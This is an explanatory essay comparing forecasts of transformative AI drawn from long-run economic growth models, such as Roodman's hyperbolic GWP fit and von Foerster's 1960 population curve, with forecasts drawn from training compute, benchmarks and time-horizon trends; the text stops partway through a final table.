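# Forecasting transformative AI from long-run economic growth, compared with forecasting from compute and benchmarks

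## What is being forecast, and from what evidence

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on the world is at least as large as that of the industrial revolution. Nobody knows whether or when it will arrive, and forecasters draw on two bodies of evidence that have little in common. One is the history of economic growth, most of which predates computers. The other is recent data on how much computing power developers use to train AI models, how well the models do on tests, and how long a task they can finish.

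In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) fitted a growth model to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. The fitted model gives even odds that the world economy will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2043, while standard economic projections have it growing by about 3% a year or less. Forecasters who follow trends in AI predict AI capabilities instead of growth rates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term means roughly an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI.

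That gap arises partly from disagreement and partly because the forecasts concern different events. Telling these causes apart requires a few definitions.

### Transformative AI and AI timelines

The term "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Readers tend to miss how high this bar is. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, attributes this to talk of a "4th industrial revolution", which usually refers to something much smaller. He charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and they changed much more after the first industrial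 revolution than around the Black Death or the two world wars. Usage still varies, and according to *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, some writers apply the term to changes on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine.

"Transformative AI" refers to a system's effects, as LessWrong's *Transformative AI* points out, whereas "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence" describe what a system can do. A system with narrow abilities could qualify as transformative if, say, it generated hypotheses and designed experiments well enough to speed up technological progress as much as the industrial revolution did. Even a system with every human intellectual ability would not qualify if nobody used it.

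In practice, definitions of transformative AI don't always separate what a system can do from the effect it has. Karnofsky added a second, more detailed definition, and one way to satisfy it is an AI able to do the tasks that make up most full-time jobs, at about the cost of employing people. Such a system could exist before it displaced any workers. The research group Epoch AI, in a definition that *Transformative AI and scenario planning for AI x-risk* quotes, counts AI that would bring a change comparable to the industrial revolution "if deployed widely". Under that definition, transformative AI arrives when a system capable of causing the change exists, even if the change has not yet happened.

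An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which a stated level of AI arrives. For example, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) cites Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra, who at the time put the chance of transformative AI at about 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. A single forecast year is usually the median of such a distribution and doesn't show how much probability lies decades to either side. The stated level matters just as much, because people comparing timelines often have different milestones in mind. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) heads its discussion of the latest forecasts "Time Until What?" for this reason.

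### World output and explosive growth

Gross world product, or GWP, is the value of all goods and services produced in the world in a year, adjusted for inflation. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) puts it at about $74 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars, twice the figure for 2000. The paper's series starts at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, which is an estimated 4 million people multiplied by $400 each, a conventional value for bare subsistence. The first two points in the series are 5,000 years apart, and the last two are nine years apart. The historians who compiled the widely used population figures half-jokingly admitted that they sometimes made up the early ones.

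Explosive growth means growth of GWP by more than 30% a year. The world economy doubles in about 23 years at 3% growth, but in under three years at 30%. Over thirty years, it would grow to about 2.4 times its initial size at 3% and more than 2,600 times at 30%. Cotra similarly defines transformative AI as AI that drives GWP growth to 20–30% a year, roughly ten times the current rate.

The historical data support two conflicting forecasts, which Davidson calls the "standard story" and the "explosive growth story". The standard story extends the trend in the richest countries, where output per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years with no sign of speeding up. The explosive growth story extends the longer-run trend in GWP, whose growth rate has risen. In the data that Davidson discusses, that rate first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900.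 The first tenfold increase took more than six thousand years and the second about five hundred, so simply continuing the sequence gives 30% within decades.

### The outside view and the inside view

Roodman frames the choice using a distinction that goes back to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. An inside view is based on the particulars of a case, and an outside view on the record of a broad class of cases. Kahneman and Tversky found that combining the two improves accuracy.

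Roodman sets out an inside view of the world economy, in which trends in population and output per person suggest that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less. Even in the United Nations' high projection, population growth falls from about 1% a year to 0.7% by 2100. American output per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820. Faster growth elsewhere looks like catching up, which ends once a country has caught up, as it did in Japan. For his outside view, Roodman ignores these particulars and examines how the growth rate has changed as output has risen over the whole historical record. He claims only that the disagreement between the two views may be informative, not that the outside view should override the inside view.

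The labels describe a way of reasoning and don't imply an early or late date. Forecasts from AI trends are inside views too, since they depend on the particulars of one technology, and they often give dates earlier than Roodman's. The standard projection could also be called an outside view, but one based on the last century or two, where Roodman uses twelve millennia. Choosing how far back to look requires judgement, because the data do not determine it.

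### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, so the doubling time stays fixed. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises as the quantity grows, so each doubling takes less time than the last. The two can look alike at first. For example, two quantities might both start at 1 and reach 2 after 20 years, even if the first keeps doubling every 20 years while each later doubling of the second takes half as long as the one before.

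| Size | Exponential series reaches it in year | Hyperbolic series reaches it in year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 40 | 30 |
| 8 | 60 | 35 |
| 16 | 80 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 100 | 38.75 |

The intervals in the last column (20, 10, 5, 2.5 and so on) total less than 40 years, however many are added. The second quantity therefore grows past any finite size before year 40, when the first has only reached 4.

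Exponential growth follows d*y*/d*t* = *s·y*, where *y* is output and *s* is a constant. The hyperbolic version that Roodman uses is d*y*/d*t* = *s·y*^(1+*B*), so the percentage growth rate is *s·y*^*B*. The acceleration exponent *B* controls how strongly the growth rate responds to the size of output. When *B* is zero, growth is exponential. When *B* is positive, each doubling takes 2^(−*B*) times as long as the one before, so output reaches infinity in a finite time, which is longer for smaller *B* if the first doubling takes the same time. The table corresponds to *B* = 1, where each doubling takes half as long as the last. With *B* = 0.5 the factor is about 0.71, and after the same first doubling of 20 years the curve would reach infinity in about 68 years instead of 40.

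The date at which such a curve reaches infinity is called its finite-time singularity. Output cannot be infinite, so the model must break down by then. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an equation of this kind to two thousand years of world population and, evidently as a joke, gave the date as Friday 13 November 2026. The day has passed, and population growth had been slowing since 1968. For GWP, Roodman's median date for infinity is 2047. His model reaches even odds of 30% growth earlier, in 2043, because the growth rate passes 30% on its way to infinity.

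A rising growth rate does not always lead to a singularity. Roodman describes a model by the demographer Ronald Lee in which growth rates depend on the logarithm of population and technology, so they rise more gently. Its solutions can keep accelerating forever while staying finite at every date.

### The evidence from AI itself

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Better algorithms get more out of each operation, so forecasters often use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by that gain. Cotra's biological anchors method uses the human brain and evolution to estimate how much computation would be enough for transformative AI.

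A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers can use it to compare models while the tasks are hard enough to separate them. Once the best models approach full marks, the scores no longer measure further progress.

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete in tests at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, produces the best-known series, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers models from 2019 on. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons from the underlying data, a fairly small set of 228 tasks and 26 AIs.

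| | Growth history | Training compute | Benchmarks and time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Value of world output | Operations used in training, often adjusted for better algorithms | Share of test tasks solved, or length of task completed |
| Length of record | About 12,000 years, with very few early points | Since the 1950s, with most of the data after 2010 | A few years for most benchmarks; models since 2019 for METR's horizon |
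| What links it to transformative AI | The process that sped up growth in the past still operates, and AI is what carries it on | Some amount of effective compute suffices for transformative abilities | Success on test tasks carries over to real work, and some score or horizon marks the ability that matters |
| What counts as arrival | GWP growth above 30% a year | A training run of sufficient size | A model that can do a stated kind of work |

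The growth record is long, but it covers the whole economy and has no data specific to AI. The AI records are more directly relevant but short, and forecasting from any of them requires a threshold that can't be derived from the trend. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe this problem in their own earlier model. That model used time horizons to set the effective compute needed for an "automated coder", an AI that the leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. They now say it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to such a system, or whether any finite one does.

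Results on tests may not carry over to ordinary work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that models manage much shorter tasks there than the benchmark trend implies, and that the gap is widening. METR has moved towards less tidy problems. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports on METR's evaluations of abilities relevant to AI research, and its full title adds that these abilities are getting harder to measure. In one of the new tests, models had to design evaluations for METR to use. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A trend based on tasks that a computer can mark may therefore be a poor guide to work that calls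 for judgement.

### Why the dates cannot be compared directly

A forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 need not conflict with a forecast of 30% growth in 2043. AI-driven explosive growth would follow the necessary capability after a lag, during which firms adopt the systems, build data centres and factories, and run into limits set by regulators and customers. If the capability came in 2027 and the lag were sixteen years, both forecasts would be right. A lag of three years would put explosive growth in 2030. Explosive growth may also never come, even if AI has the capability.

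A forecast based on compute needs an extra first step, because a sufficiently large training run may become affordable before anyone carries it out, and the resulting model may not work as hoped. Cotra's forecast shows how much can depend on such a step, because she defines transformative AI by its effect on world growth, while her method estimates the computation required to train a model.

It is also hard to convert a growth forecast into a forecast of transformative AI. Roodman's model has no variable for AI, so 30% growth in 2043 would count as transformative AI only if AI were the cause. Roodman considers AI the most plausible cause, but that is his judgement rather than an output of the model. AI could also transform the world without explosive growth. Karnofsky's detailed definition of transformative AI includes surveillance and autonomous weapons, which might change who holds power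 far more than they change output.

Much of the expert disagreement is also about the step from capability to growth. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI specialists, forecasters with strong records and members of the public. They asked separately how capable AI would be by 2030 and how the US economy would fare at each level of capability. In their "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and an ability counts only if the system performs as cheaply and reliably as a human.

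Even in that scenario, the median economist expected annual growth of 3.5% by 2050. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports an 80% range of 1% to 7% for that forecast, far below the 30% that defines explosive growth. The figures cover only one rich country, and they do not show who is right. But an economist could accept the AI forecasters' whole capability timeline and still reject the growth model's date. Karger and colleagues broke down experts' disagreement over long-run outcomes and traced most of it to different beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less of it to the pace of AI progress.

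## How a growth model turns the historical record into a date

A growth forecast needs a series of past sizes of an economy or population, and a rule that links size to growth. The forecaster fits the rule to the series and runs it forward until growth reaches a chosen level or the curve goes to infinity. In 1960 three members of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois did this for world population. The date they predicted has passed, so anyone can check the calculation from start to finish.

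### The population forecast of 1960

Biologists usually assumed that a population grows more slowly as it gets larger, because crowded animals compete for food and make easier prey. Fruit flies in a milk bottle level off this way. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, argued that people are different because they communicate, so a larger population can form larger coalitions and improve its living conditions. Its growth rate might therefore rise with its numbers. They set the growth rate equal to *a*·*N*^(1/*k*), where *N* is the number of people and *a* and *k* are constants estimated from the data.

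Solving that rule for population at a given date gives

*N* = *K* / (*T* − *t*)^*k*

where *t* is the date, *T* is the date at which population becomes infinite, and *K* is another constant. On a chart with logarithmic scales for both population and the years left until *T*, the curve becomes a straight line, which makes it easy to compare with data.

A literature search produced 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and any that looked like copies of one another were dropped. The best fit put *k* at 0.990 ± 0.009, *K* at 179 billion and *T* at 2026.87 ± 5.5 years. The curve typically missed the estimates by about 7%. Because *k* is so close to one, the equation roughly divides 179 billion by the number of years left until *T*. For 1960, 67 years before *T*, that gives about 2.7 billion people, and the figure doubles whenever the time left halves. The acceleration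 exponent *B* is 1/*k*, or about 1.01, so each doubling of population also roughly doubles its growth rate.

The date 2026.87 falls in mid-November, and von Foerster's birthday was 13 November. The margin was more than five years either way, so the choice of day had no statistical meaning.

Von Foerster and colleagues also applied the curve to the past. They estimated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years from the evidence of his own time, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The equation gives about 200,000 people a million years ago, which is not absurd. It also puts the first human being 200 billion years ago, although astronomers in von Foerster's day thought the universe was about 24 billion years old. Von Foerster and colleagues expected inconsistencies that far back, because the equation assumes that people can communicate.

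The form of the equation also means that any positive acceleration exponent takes the curve to infinity, so the estimates only determine when this happens. The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse makes this point in an article summarised in Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما أخطأ العلماء في موعد نهاية العالم* (2026). He thinks von Foerster chose the equation to guarantee a striking result, and that how any model is built limits the results it can give, though usually less obviously than here.

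### How long the curve held

Demographers and mathematicians objected at once. *Science*, which had published the paper, printed letters calling it "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", according to the historian Alan MacEachern's account in SciTechDaily, *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). One objection is that a population cannot double in less than nine months, the length of a pregnancy (The Week, *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday*, 2026). The equation's doubling time is about half the time left before its predicted date, so it fell below nine months in 2025.

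In 1962 the demographer Harold Dorn wrote that events would prove the forecast unreliable in record time. He was wrong about the speed. The equation gives 3.97 billion people for 1980, but Al Bayan's *لماذا حدد علماء في 1960 الـ13 من نوفمبر 2026 لنهاية العالم؟* gives the actual figure as 4.41 billion, so population was ahead of a curve that critics had called absurd. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published an update in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (listed in his *Papers on World Population*). Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds population still ahead in 1994, about halfway from publication to the predicted date, whereas SciTechDaily says it began to fall short around 1993.

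After that the gap opened quickly. The equation gives 63 billion people for the start of 2024. The United Nations estimate for that year is 8.2 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*.

The growth rate peaked decades before the total fell behind the forecast. The essay *1960* (2019), on the blog Slate Star Codex, dates the departure from the hyperbolic path to 1961. IBTimes UK puts peak growth at about 2.3% in 1963, and Roodman puts it at 2.1% in 1968. The total could still stay ahead into the 1990s because the world had been growing faster than the equation required. The required rate is roughly one divided by the years left before the equation's predicted date, or about 1.5% in 1963. That rate kept climbing as actual growth slowed, and by 1984 it had passed 2.3%, the highest of these estimates of the peak, so from then on the lead could only shrink. Someone who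 checked only the total would have seen the forecast confirmed for some thirty years after the growth rate stopped following the pattern.

Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist who studies population, told Popular Science that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right" (*In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, 2026). The demographer Dalkhat Ediev explains why in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*. Falling death rates, above all among children, had driven most of the rapid growth of recent centuries. Once few children were dying, further declines could no longer speed up growth much. Von Foerster and his colleagues had called for a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold population steady by cutting families to just above two children. Ediev thinks people already had one built in, since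 in surveys almost everywhere they say they want about two children. He still thinks the equation's long fit may reflect a real feedback in which more people produce more knowledge, which keeps more people alive.

An October 2026 essay in *Science* by the economist Javier Birchenall, as quoted in Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth’s Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), credits the equation with beating conventional projections, which were repeatedly too low during the 1960s and 1970s. In his view, the mistake was to treat a temporary demographic pattern as a permanent law, and the mathematics was not at fault. He illustrates this with a mock forecast that extends Japan's current population decline to the whole world and leaves the planet empty in 3108. Tiroler Tageszeitung reports that he applies the same caution to forecasts of technology and AI, where present rates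 of progress may be real and important without leading to endlessly accelerating growth.

In a counterpart to the story about Charlemagne, Birchenall calculates that an observer in 200 BCE who extended Neolithic trends would have expected population to reach its present size by the year 1000. A forecast of this kind therefore depends heavily on which period of history it extrapolates from. Ediev says the 1960 equation matches the data exceptionally well from about 1600 to the middle of the twentieth century, a much shorter period than the two thousand years in the original fit.

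### Kremer's mechanism

Von Foerster and his colleagues said little about how coalitions of people raise the growth rate. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer supplied an economic mechanism, building on work by the demographer Ronald Lee. Kremer's population figures resembled those in von Foerster's 1960 paper but went back a million years.

Kremer's basic model combines Malthus's idea about population with a newer one about inventions. Output is *A*·*N*^α, where *A* is the level of technology, *N* is population and α is less than one. Because land is fixed, doubling the number of workers less than doubles output. The model also assumes, as Malthus did, that people have children whenever they can feed them, so population rises until output per person is back at subsistence. Better technology then supports more people without making them richer. If α is one half, doubling *A* lets the same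 land support four times as many people.

The newer idea is that everyone can use an invention once someone has made it. If each person has the same small chance of a useful discovery, twice as many people make twice as many discoveries, and technology improves at a rate proportional to *N*. Population grows in step with technology, so its growth rate is proportional to *N* as well:

growth rate of *N* = constant × *N*

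This is hyperbolic growth with *B* equal to one, almost exactly the exponent that von Foerster and his colleagues had estimated without any economics.

To test the model's prediction, Kremer ran a regression (a statistical fit of one quantity on another) of the population growth rate in each period on the population at the start of the period. He found a strong positive relationship over most of the record, but it broke down as growth slowed in recent decades.

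This supports the mechanism, though more weakly than a million years of data might suggest. Population was tiny by modern standards for most of that time, so nearly all the early observations bunch near zero and the last few centuries largely determine the slope. The early figures are also conjectural, and two things can rise together over a long period without one causing the other.

### Roodman's series and equation

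Population growth slowed and left the hyperbolic path, but growth in total output did not slow as much, because people grew richer. Roodman therefore fitted his model to gross world product, which he considers a better measure of a society's capacity to innovate than population. Earlier, in 2000, the economist Robin Hanson studied output over very long periods, using figures compiled mainly by Brad De Long.

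The series starts in 10,000 BCE and ends with $73.6 trillion in 2019. Roodman did not go back a million years, as Kremer did, because the numbers are especially doubtful that early and because he thinks knowledge grew differently before language evolved, 40,000 to 50,000 years ago. Until then, a new technique may have spread no faster than the descendants of whoever invented it.

Until about 1800 most people lived close to subsistence, so the early GWP figures are mostly population figures multiplied by a nearly constant income. That makes them easier to estimate, but it also means that for most of the record Roodman's data contain much the same information as Kremer's. The two series diverge mainly in the last two centuries, when output per person rose sharply.

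On an ordinary scale, the series looks like a hockey stick. With output on a logarithmic scale, steady exponential growth would appear as a straight line, but the data curve well away from one. Roodman then put the years left before 2047 on a logarithmic scale too, as von Foerster and his colleagues had done. On these axes, the points from the first farmers to 2019 lie close to a straight line. The agricultural and industrial revolutions look like small deviations from it, although Roodman's tests find that nineteenth-century growth broke with the earlier pattern.

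That line corresponds to the earlier hyperbolic equation, where the growth rate *g* equals *s*·*y*^*B*, and the slope of the line determines *B*. On Roodman's line, output is $500 trillion ten years before it becomes infinite and $30.7 quadrillion one year before. Output therefore rises about 61-fold as the time left falls from ten years to one. Solving 10^(1/*B*) = 61 gives a *B* of about 0.56. The worked figures below use 0.55.

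An exponent of 0.55 means that the growth rate doubles whenever GWP rises by a factor of 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5. In the population equation, the growth rate doubles whenever population doubles. So output in Roodman's model accelerates less sharply than population did in the 1960 forecast, but it still accelerates without limit.

### From the equation to a date

The equation gives growth in terms of output. To get a date, a forecaster needs growth in terms of time. A change of variable makes the rule d*y*/d*t* = *s*·*y*^(1+*B*) easy to solve. Let *u* = *y*^(−*B*), which gets smaller as output grows. Differentiating gives

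d*u*/d*t* = −*B*·*y*^(−*B*−1)·d*y*/d*t* = −*B*·*s*

so *u* falls by the same amount every year. A quantity that falls steadily reaches zero on a definite date, and when *u* is zero, output is infinite. If *T* is that date, then at any earlier time *t*

*y*^(−*B*) = *s*·*B*·(*T* − *t*)

The growth rate *g* is *s*·*y*^*B*, which is *s* divided by the left-hand side. Dividing *s* by the right-hand side cancels *s* altogether:

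*g* = 1 / (*B*·(*T* − *t*))

On this curve, the growth rate depends only on the exponent and the time left, and halving the time left doubles the growth rate.

Take *B* = 0.55 and *T* = 2047. In 2020 there are 27 years left, so *g* is 1/(0.55 × 27), or 6.7%. This is a continuous rate, which compounds at every instant, and it raises output by 7.0% over a full year. Growth of 30% over a year corresponds to a continuous rate of 0.262, the natural logarithm of 1.3. Setting *g* to 0.262 gives

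*T* − *t* = 1 / (0.55 × 0.262) ≈ 6.9 years

so the curve passes 30% growth early in 2040. The table follows it from the actual GWP of $73.6 trillion in 2019.

| Year | Years left | Continuous growth rate | Equivalent annual growth | GWP, trillions of 1990 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 27 | 6.7% | 7.0% | 79 |
| 2030 | 17 | 10.7% | 11.3% | 182 |
| 2037 | 10 | 18.2% | 19.9% | 478 |
| 2040 | 7 | 26.0% | 29.7% | 915 |
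| 2046 | 1 | 182% | 516% | 31,500 |

The growth rate in the first row is already nearly twice the recent average. GWP doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.7% a year. The equation gives a higher figure because it derives growth from the size of the economy, following the pattern of earlier centuries in which growth sped up as the economy got larger, and ignores how fast the economy has grown lately. If a forecaster starts instead from the 3.7% average and keeps *B* at 0.55, GWP reaches infinity about 50 years after 2019 rather than 28. The date is therefore quite sensitive to whether the forecaster trusts the long-run relationship or the last twenty years.

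### Adding randomness

A smooth curve can't represent shocks such as the fall of Rome, the Black Death or the world wars. Roodman wanted a model that includes random shocks with lasting effects, since a setback in one century leaves a smaller economy to grow in the next. He also wanted randomness because models that include it handle unevenly spaced data better. Finally, he hoped it would address the problem of infinity, because the fitted model might make infinite output possible but not inevitable.

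Roodman used the Itô calculus, a branch of mathematics for quantities subject to continual random shocks. Economists had used it to value stock options. Roodman's model keeps the tendency for growth to rise with output and adds random shocks. He estimated the strength of both from the GWP series.

Roodman used the fitted model to simulate twenty alternative histories of GWP, each starting at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE. Like the real series, they generally grow at an accelerating rate, with occasional declines, but their timing varies. One reaches infinity by 3000 BCE, and others still have not by 5000 CE. He then ran 10,000 histories, varying the model's constants slightly in each to account for uncertainty in the fit. Actual GWP stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of these simulations.

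In the model, output still almost always reaches infinity. Starting from 10,000 BCE, the chance that a path never explodes is about 1 in 100 million, and the median explosion date is 1527. Starting from actual output in 2019, the chance of no explosion falls to 1 in 10^69, and the median date becomes 2047, with a 95% range of roughly 2031 to 2063.

Those odds hold only if the equation has the right form. The simulations cover random events and errors in estimating the constants, but Roodman notes that they leave out uncertainty about the structure of the model. The 1960 forecast also had a margin of error, five and a half years either way, but the outcome fell outside it because population growth stopped fitting the equation. The 16-year range likewise does not account for a change in the process that generates growth.

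The random model reaches even odds of 30% growth in 2043, about three years after the smooth curve reaches 30%. Part of the gap comes from how one measures growth. The smooth curve's instantaneous growth rate passes 30% early in 2040, but output is not 30% higher than a year earlier until the second half of 2040. Rounding *B* makes little difference, since any value between 0.5 and 0.6 puts the threshold six to eight years before the curve reaches infinity.

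The remainder comes from replacing one smooth curve with thousands of random paths. The date 2047 is the median across those paths, and the time between passing 30% growth and reaching infinity varies from path to path. Subtracting a typical gap from the median date for infinity therefore may not give the median date for 30% growth. Suppose there were only three paths, which passed 30% in 2034, 2043 and 2044 and reached infinity in 2041, 2047 and 2060. The gaps are 7, 4 and 16 years, so the median gap is 7 years, but the median dates, 2043 and 2047, are only 4 years apart. A three-year difference is also small compared with a range that spans more than thirty years.

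### What the infinity means

With randomness added, Roodman's model fits the past well but still makes an impossible prediction. He considers several ways to resolve this. The simplest is that the future may not follow the historical pattern. Technology may have limits, and he points to aviation, where progress in the half century since the Moon landing and the first jumbo jets has been modest compared with the half century before. He also notes that earlier slowdowns in growth ended in new bursts of innovation, so he does not think anyone can tell yet whether the current slowdown is permanent.

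He finds it more useful to treat infinity as a sign that the model is being applied outside the conditions in which it works. As the curve steepens, some factor that hardly mattered before must start to matter. He quotes Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who interpret such a singularity as a sign of an abrupt change of regime, comparable to a phase transition in physics. On that reading, the date has some meaning as an indication of when the regime changes, even though the infinite value predicted for that date is meaningless.

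The equation neglects delay. It treats innovation as a continuous flow that spreads around the world instantly, whereas real inventions take time to develop and adopt. Roodman illustrates this with a toy economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output per year. Over the first generation, investment adds one unit to every input. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. In later generations investment grows in proportion to output, so each input rises to 6 and then 42, and output rises to 36 and then 1,764. Growth accelerates rapidly, but output remains finite after any number of steps. Accounting for delay would therefore remove the impossible forecast of infinite output, but could still leave a forecast of a very large economy.

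The simplest model also leaves out natural resources. Roodman ran a simulation that included a stock of them, which sunlight slowly replenishes and economic activity depletes. Output takes off as before, but then resources collapse and output collapses with them. He does not offer this as a forecast. People respond to shortages, whereas his equations hold fixed the damage that each unit of output causes. Still, the simulation shows that a model can reproduce the long acceleration without predicting endless growth, so it would be a mistake to dismiss every accelerating model because the simplest one reaches infinity.

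Roodman concludes that the infinity is a sign of instability. An economy whose growth rate rises with its size tends to diverge from any steady path, and it could go upwards, downwards or in some more complicated direction. He suspects that realistic models of long-run development are unstable. He does not predict any particular event in 2047.

On this reading, the forecast of 30% growth is not absurd, since growth at that rate is finite. But the smooth curve reaches 30% growth only seven years before it reaches infinity, after GWP has grown more than twelvefold from its 2019 level. The forecast therefore depends on the equation holding almost until the point where it must fail. If delays, shortages or a change in behaviour intervene earlier, the economy will leave the curve before growth reaches 30%, much as population left its own curve decades before 2026.

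## Reasons for relying on the growth record

Forecasters can use a fitted growth curve in two ways. The strong use is to read a date off it. If growth has even odds of reaching 30% by 2043, then something will probably cause such growth by about then, and AI is the most plausible cause. The modest use is to cite only the fact that growth has sped up enormously before, in answer to people who say that transformative AI must be very improbable because it would be so unlike anything in history.

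Most defenders of the growth record, including Roodman, defend only the modest use. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, quotes Roodman as saying that readers should take his projection loosely, as "merely adding plausibility to an upswing in the next century". Davidson, in a report for Open Philanthropy, calls explosive growth by 2100 "plausible but far from certain".

### The burden of proof

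Karnofsky wrote his essay in 2021 to examine a reaction he once had himself, that transformative AI this century is a wild idea and therefore needs very good arguments. He had in mind AI that could automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology, which he calls PASTA.

He thinks the reaction "that's too wild" usually rests on a simple way of looking at a claim that makes it seem very unlikely. For example, if a founder says her startup will be the next Google, one can reply that hardly any of the huge number of startups end up like Google. Her claim therefore starts with a low probability, and she needs evidence strong enough to overcome it.

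The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for over two hundred years, while PASTA (AI that automates scientific and technological advancement) could mean growth of 100% a year or more. One argument is that if such a change were near, growth should already be picking up, but in the most developed economies it is stagnating. Karnofsky considers this a reasonable view, and it makes him especially sceptical of forecasts that put transformative AI in 2036 or earlier.

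He answers that two centuries is a short stretch of economic history, and that the longer record of acceleration points to explosive growth within decades. The steady growth of the last two centuries could then be a "blip" that ends when new technology restarts the acceleration.

The argument from the growth record has some force against the claim that nothing as dramatic as transformative AI could happen, because it assumes nothing about AI. A forecaster who thinks AI is unlike any earlier technology may be wrong, but that mistake can't have affected estimates of how many people lived in 5000 BCE. The growth record is therefore an independent check on the claim. If the argument is sound, it shows that rapid change is not absurd, but it doesn't give a date or a probability.

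Karnofsky compares the growth record with other starting points, one of which is a count of centuries. Humans have existed for 50,000 to 5 million years, depending on the definition. If the future is about as long as the past, there are 1,000 to 100,000 centuries in all, and the chance that this one is the most important is at most one in a thousand. Karnofsky replies that an ordinary century would not contain the first programmable computers, and that civilisation is only about 10,000 years old. But when he redoes the calculation with the start of a galaxy-wide civilisation as the important event, he still gets only about one in a thousand. He puts the actual chance at 15–30%, so other evidence has to raise the odds more than a hundredfold.

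Another Open Philanthropy report bases a starting probability on how long people have been trying to build AI, how much effort they have put in, and the fact that they have not yet succeeded. The field is usually dated to 1956, so it was only about 65 years old when Karnofsky wrote, and the coming decades could contain a large share of all the effort ever made.

| By | Starting probability of artificial general intelligence (best guess) | Karnofsky's own probability of transformative AI |
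|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 8% | more than 10% |
| 2060 | 13% | about 50% |
| 2100 | 20% | about two thirds |

The two columns are nearly equal for 2036. For 2060, Karnofsky's figure is almost four times the starting probability, and evidence about AI itself has to justify most of the difference. He also discloses that he was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, which published both this report and the growth studies he cites.

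### A record that includes earlier transformations

The growth record includes the agricultural and industrial revolutions, whereas AI trends cover a short period in which nothing on that scale has happened. Roodman points out that hardly anyone foresaw either revolution. Someone forecasting from the previous two centuries would have missed both, which is a reason to doubt forecasting that way now.

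However, two transformations are not many to generalise from. Counting two in about a hundred centuries gives a 2% chance per century, while Roodman's curve, fitted to the same history, implies that an explosion this century is almost certain. The estimates differ because counting treats transformations as equally likely in every century, whereas the curve treats them as parts of one continuous acceleration.

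In *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky considers how his case would change if history consisted of separate periods, each with much faster growth than the last, rather than one continuous acceleration. The question would then be whether another such period might follow. He cites Hanson, who extended the pattern of past periods and found that the next could begin within a century, with the economy doubling every two weeks or faster. Karnofsky sees no strong reason to expect the periods to follow a regular pattern. He concludes that the modest use would still hold, though in a somewhat weaker form. The strong use would need a new calculation.

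### Why today's growth rate cannot last

In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky argues that economic growth of a few percent a year is strange and has to end fairly soon by the standards of human history. He charts the same data from 1950 and from 5000 BCE, and the steady line in the first chart is a tiny piece of the steep end of the second. His argument challenges the objection that AI would break a steady trend, because that objection assumes such growth is normal.

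His calculation assumes growth of 2% a year, his estimate for the richest economies. At that rate output doubles about every 35 years, or some 234 times in 8,200 years, which would make the economy about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time because even light would take longer. Each available atom would therefore have to support several economies the size of today's world economy.

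A faster-growing economy reaches a given size sooner. Karnofsky gives approximate limits for economies that double every year or every month, and the same calculation works for other growth rates.

| Growth rate | Doubling time | Time to reach 3 × 10^70 times today's output |
|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 35 years | 8,200 years |
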